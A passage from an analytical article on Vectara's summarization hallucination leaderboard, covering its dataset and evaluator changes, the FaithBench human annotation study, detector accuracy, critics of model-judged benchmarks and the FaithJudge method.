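The top of the leaderboard was even more crowded by August 2025, when Vectara listed 14 models with rates between 0.6% and 1.4%, led by AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B. None of the other 13 can be distinguished from the leader by the same standard.

Vectara gave this clustering as a reason for starting a new leaderboard in late 2025. Its dataset has 7,731 articles from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts, such as a passage from a processor reference manual. The extra articles cut the standard error of a 2% hallucination rate from 0.49 percentage points to 0.16.

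Vectara also changed the prompt, which now limits a summary to 20% of the original's length and gives models a fixed sentence for declining to summarize. Each model's hallucination rate covers only the articles it summarized, so a model can lower its rate by declining the hardest ones. Vectara therefore publishes each model's answer rate too, and it left models that summarized less than 95% of the articles out of its chart of the top 25.

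The lowest rate at launch was 3.3%, for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6% and missed the top 25. Several models that the old leaderboard had also covered were above 10%:

| Model | Old leaderboard, August 2025 | New leaderboard, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning effort), 4.9% (minimal) | Above 10% |
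| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| Grok-4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (original), 7.7% (May 2025 version) | Above 10% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite went from 44th place to first, although its hallucination rate rose slightly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had ranked above it on the old leaderboard and now had at least three times its rate.

Vectara attributes the higher rates to the harder dataset. Its results partly support this, because the same evaluator scored the whole new dataset and found higher rates for complex articles and generally for longer ones. But Vectara had also changed the evaluator, from HHEM-2.1 to HHEM-2.3. If 10% of summaries contained hallucinations, an evaluator with a recall of 75.8% would flag at least 7.6% of summaries, compared with 5.9% for HHEM-2.1-Open. Some of the increase may therefore come from better detection. Vectara hasn't published HHEM-2.3's rates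 for the old summaries, which would show how much.

Vectara was still using HHEM-2.3 and the larger dataset in May 2026, according to a listing of the project by the software agency DEV.co.

The leaderboard has produced three series of rates, and joining them creates a false trend. The lowest rate was 3.0% in November 2023, 0.6% in August 2025 and 3.3% in late 2025. On a single chart, hallucinations would appear to fall by four-fifths and then rise more than fivefold within a few months. The change of evaluator alone lowered GPT-4's rate from 3.0% to 1.8%, a drop equal to half of the apparent improvement. The later rise combines the effects of new articles, a new prompt, a new evaluator and a different group of models.

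No simple conversion factor can make the two series of rates comparable. Llama 2 70B and Llama 2 7B were half a point apart under HHEM-1.0 and 5.4 points apart under HHEM-2.1, so a rate of about 5% in the first series could correspond to anything from 6% to 11% in the second. Scoring the original summaries with HHEM-2.3 would remove the difference in evaluators, but comparing models across the old and new articles would also require new summaries from the older models, some of which their developers may no longer offer.

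## Human annotation and the dispute over models judging models

Vectara has defended its use of a model as the judge since the leaderboard began. In the FAQ of its November 2023 README, it argues that a crowdsourced evaluation is a one-time effort that goes out of date immediately, while an evaluator can score new models as they appear. It also cites repeatability and says that building a model to detect hallucinations is "much easier" than building one that never hallucinates. Vectara concludes that an evaluator can replace human raters as long as its judgments are highly correlated with theirs.

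In August 2024, Vectara also argued against using LLMs as judges, warning that a language model assessing a similar model's output can produce an "echo chamber" effect. It presented HHEM, a trained classifier, as more reliable but didn't test for the effect.

The argument about scale is sound. The largest human study of the leaderboard's summaries needed 11 annotators to label 750 of them, and the full leaderboard has about 108,000.

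Repeatability is a weaker defence, partly because Vectara stopped releasing the evaluator used to calculate the rates, and partly because a repeatable process can repeat the same mistake. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, also want hallucination benchmarks to be repeatable and open, but in their case study the metrics lacked validity when experts were absent from the early stages of creating the data.

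The defence therefore depends on the correlation with human raters, and in 2023 Vectara had only indirect evidence of that. In its launch post, Vectara reported a balanced accuracy of 76.4% for HHEM-1.0 on SummaC, a benchmark of mostly summaries from models older than ChatGPT. It reported no human labels for the leaderboard's own summaries.

Even a crude measure can correlate well with human judgments. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dusek and Mahamood, 2025) compared automatic measures with human judgments of short hotel descriptions. Simple word overlap had a correlation of 0.63 with the human judgments and often beat more complex methods on unfamiliar kinds of text, even though it doesn't account for who did what to whom.

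### What the annotators did

*FaithBench* supplied the missing human labels in 2025. Nine of its 16 authors worked at Vectara. The team took the leaderboard's summaries by ten models and looked for passages that were difficult for detectors, because software can already find the obvious errors. A passage qualified if five detectors disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries. The detectors were HHEM-2.1-Open, Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges.

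Some of the leaderboard's passages are designed to trick models. One mentions "Hourglass", a song by the duo Disclosure, and then *Hourglass*, an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrote that the song appears on Taylor's album.

After the researchers removed passages with stray captions and advertisements, 75 passages and 750 summaries remained. Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. Two or three of them read each summary and labeled every suspect phrase. The most severe label became the label of the whole summary. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

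| Label | Meaning | Example | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The source supports everything | | 175 |
| Benign | Unsupported, but acceptable to a reader as common knowledge or sound reasoning | "President Biden" becomes "Joe Biden" | 74 |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | A delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours" | 77 |
| Unwanted | Clearly unsupported or contradicted, and not benign | "The Earth was believed flat" becomes "The Earth was flat" | 424 |

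The researchers measured agreement among annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.749 for telling "consistent" summaries from "unwanted" ones. It fell to 0.679 with "benign" as a third category, and to 0.582 when the third category was "questionable" instead and benign summaries counted as consistent.

These figures come from a second round, in which the annotators discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked independently, alpha was as low as 0 in some cases. Even specialists missed hallucinations that they acknowledged once a colleague pointed them out. An evaluator that matched one careful person working alone could therefore do badly against these labels.

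### The human ranking

The table shows the share of each model's 75 summaries that contained a hallucination under each of three definitions, and the model's rank among the ten on Vectara's leaderboard.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign | Leaderboard place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0% | 54.7% | 68.0% | 3 |
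| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 56.0% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 66.7% | 77.3% | 5 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% | 7 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 65.3% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 8 |
| Command-R | 68.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3% | 77.3% | 84.0% | 10 |

The two rankings broadly match. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, the leaderboard reverses the human order in five or six, depending on the definition. A random order would reverse about half.

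Tamber and colleagues found a much weaker match for the same ten models, with 16 reversed pairs. They combined the annotators' labels by majority vote, but that is unlikely to account for ten extra reversals. They may also have used a later version of the leaderboard. Until someone explains the difference, the close match in the table is less secure than it looks.

The October 2024 preprint of *FaithBench* gives slightly different figures from the published version. It describes 660 summaries of 66 passages, though its percentages for individual models fit 61 passages. HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 55.68% in the preprint and 55.27% in the published version, while HHEM-2.1-Open had 51.37% and 51.98%. The highest score changed most, from 57.65% for GPT-4-Turbo in the preprint to 62.31% in the published version, which tested more methods.

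### Near-chance verdicts on single summaries

The published version of *FaithBench* reports only balanced accuracy and macro-F1 for each detector, but readers can calculate the underlying counts from these two values and the number of summaries in each class. Here, the 501 unwanted or questionable summaries count as hallucinated, and the other 249 count as faithful.

| Detector | Hallucinated summaries flagged (of 501) | Faithful summaries flagged (of 249) | Balanced accuracy |
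|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 150 | 81 | 48.70% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 44 | 12 | 51.98% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 87 | 17 | 55.27% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80 | 9 | 56.18% |
| o1-mini as judge | 130 | 9 | 61.17% |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 236 | 56 | 62.31% |

These are among the few results for the commercial HHEM-2.1 on the leaderboard's own documents. HHEM-2.1 missed 83% of the hallucinated summaries, although it caught about twice as many as HHEM-2.1-Open. It wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful summaries, compared with 33% for HHEM-1.0. That difference supports the explanation that the leaderboard's lowest hallucination rates fell in 2024 because the new evaluator raised fewer false alarms.

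The choice of passages makes all the detectors look worse than they are. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60% or 40%, however good they are elsewhere. Over many such summaries, the average moves towards 50%. In the preprint, the five detectors used to choose the passages had an average balanced accuracy of 51.5%.

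HHEM-2.1-Open was one of those five, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered its score. When they had it judge single claims, which weren't used in the selection, its balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 52.6% to 66.7%. Selection can't fully explain this increase, because HHEM-1.0 wasn't one of the five and also improved, from 50.5% to 59.3%.

### How the ranking can survive

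An evaluator can be much less accurate when it is used to rank models than when it is used to judge a single summary. If it misses the same share of every model's hallucinations, the measured rates are all too low, but the order stays the same. Random errors also tend to cancel out over hundreds of documents.

HHEM-2.1 can't reliably rank models on the 75 hard passages alone. At its error rates there, it would flag about 12.5% of GPT-4o's summaries and 15.7% of Command-R's, although human annotators found hallucinations in 53% and 84%. The expected gap is between two and three summaries, which could easily disappear by chance. The leaderboard's order must come mainly from the other documents, which make up more than 90% of the total and on which the detectors agreed more often. That order matches the human one if the models that do badly on hard passages also do badly on ordinary ones.

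The ranking becomes unreliable when the evaluator's errors depend on the model. Claude-3.5-Sonnet tied for third place on unwanted hallucinations but came seventh when benign ones were also counted, because 16 of its 75 summaries had nothing worse than a benign addition. Vectara's leaderboard placed it sixth. An evaluator that treats all unsupported statements alike disadvantages a model that adds harmless background.

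The human labels support Vectara's published rates less well than its ranking. Annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 30 of the 75 GPT-4o summaries they checked. The leaderboard uses 1,000 documents, so even if GPT-4o's other 925 summaries were flawless, its true rate would be 3.0%, twice the 1.5% that Vectara published in April 2025. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the minimum is 3.3%, against a published 1.9%. The labeling is strict, because one annotator's severe label was enough to count a summary, but these minimums exclude questionable and benign cases.

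These results also undercut the claim that detecting hallucinations is much easier than avoiding them. The claim may be true of obvious errors, but GPT-4o as a judge caught only 16% of the hallucinated summaries. The comparison also makes sense only if the summary has to be useful, since a program can easily avoid hallucinations by copying its source.

### Critics outside Vectara

Lech Mazur, who maintains a separate hallucination benchmark, objected that using a model to evaluate summaries led to a very high error rate and different rankings, and called the approach potentially very misleading. Mazur's benchmark instead counts how often models invent answers to questions that a person has confirmed the document doesn't answer.

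The human labels support Mazur on the error rate, at least for hard passages, but less so on rankings. A different ranking on Mazur's benchmark would not show that Vectara's ranking is wrong, because a model can summarize faithfully and still be misled by a question.

The newsletter *The Prompt* criticized Vectara's leaderboard because a model that copies its source gets a perfect score, and because readers can't tell how the judge decides or whether people would agree with it. The newsletter also found it unclear whether true additions count as errors, such as calling Madrid the capital of Spain when the article mentions only Madrid. It suspected that the test penalizes fuller, more heavily paraphrased summaries.

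Vectara concedes that a model could defeat the test by copying the source text, but treats summary quality as a separate matter. Tamber and colleagues argue that the hallucination rate is still informative because, in practice, models hallucinate when they summarize.

Under Vectara's definition, the Madrid example is a hallucination because any unsupported addition counts as one. *FaithBench* introduced the benign label because, it said, users often value the knowledge models add. The leaderboard has no such category, so its hallucination rate is more useful to a law firm that wants nothing beyond its own files than to a reader who would welcome the context.

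The suspicion about paraphrase is harder to assess. HHEM-2.1 wrongly flagged only 17 of the 249 faithful summaries in FaithBench, so false alarms are not its main weakness. But the published figures don't show whether those false alarms fall mostly on heavily paraphrased summaries.

### Vectara's commercial interest

Vectara sells access to the evaluator that produces the leaderboard's hallucination rates. Its August 2024 announcement of HHEM-2.1 ends with an invitation to open an account and use the model. The ranking also serves as advertising for partners. In a testimonial on Intel's *Vectara* page, Vectara praises Intel's Neural-Chat-7B for its leaderboard result and calls HHEM the number one hallucination detection model on Hugging Face.

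Vectara also ranks its own language model, Mockingbird. In the 2023 launch post, Vectara announced plans for summarization models with lower hallucination rates than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models it was then offering customers. A company that owns the judge could train its model on the judge's scores or discard versions that score badly. Other developers could do the same with HHEM-1.0, but they don't have the weights of HHEM-2.1. There is no evidence that Vectara did this, but FaithBench can't help rule it out because Mockingbird isn't among its ten models.

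The best answer to the suspicion is Vectara's own published research. Its researchers reported that HHEM performed near chance on FaithBench and then proposed a method that outperformed HHEM, which a company concerned only with marketing would be unlikely to have done.

### FaithJudge, a judge with human examples

That method, FaithJudge, is a form of LLM-as-a-judge. Tamber and colleagues give a language model the article, the new summary, and other models' summaries of the same article with the hallucinations marked by people. The judge can use these examples to find similar mistakes in the new summary.

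They tested it on FaithBench by hiding one summary's labels and showing the judge the other nine annotated summaries. The table compares balanced accuracy with and without the annotated examples, using each model's best result from three ordinary prompts.

| Judge | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
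| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Tamber and colleagues left benign and questionable summaries out of the 84.0% figure. On a poster about the work, they report 77.6% when those summaries count as hallucinated, compared with 65.2% for the same judge without examples. FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 summaries that a majority of annotators had labelled benign and flagged the other 34, so it doesn't resolve the dispute over harmless additions.

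FaithJudge can detect small changes of meaning. It flagged a summary in which xAI's Grok-3 called paraxylene, an industrial chemical, "carcinogenic", where the news report had described it as "reportedly carcinogenic". It also flagged Grok-3's claim that a chemical plant had been relocated from the city of Xiamen, when the authorities had only planned to build it there.

FaithJudge weakens Vectara's 2024 case against LLM judges. RAGAS, the most accurate method on FaithBench before it, was already an LLM judge, and FaithJudge, a better one, beats HHEM-2.1-Open by more than 30 points. Tamber and colleagues also tested whether judges favour their own output. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash ranked itself second, behind o3-mini-high, while o3-mini-high and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick both ranked Gemini first. This is evidence against the simplest kind of echo chamber, in which a model prefers its own output,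 at least for judges given human examples. Language models could still miss the same errors as one another.

Vectara's complaint that LLM judges are unstable has more support. *FaithBench* found that GPT-4o judged worse with a prompt from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark than with a simpler prompt, scoring 52.19% against 56.18%. When Tamber and colleagues tested versions of both prompts on the clear cases from the same collection, the FACTS version scored higher, 65.9% against 62.5%. However, results also change when a classifier's owner replaces it, as Claude 2's rate did when it doubled. The objection about cost also stands, since Tamber and colleagues use a single judge to save computation.

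FaithJudge needs human-annotated summaries of every article it covers. It became more sensitive to hallucinations as the researchers supplied more of these summaries, but even with nine it flagged too few summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen. Tamber and colleagues also noticed some errors in FaithBench's human labels. Vectara kept HHEM for its larger leaderboard of late 2025, which has 7,731 articles. Ten annotated summaries for each article would total 77,310, about 100 times as many as the 11 annotators labelled for FaithBench.
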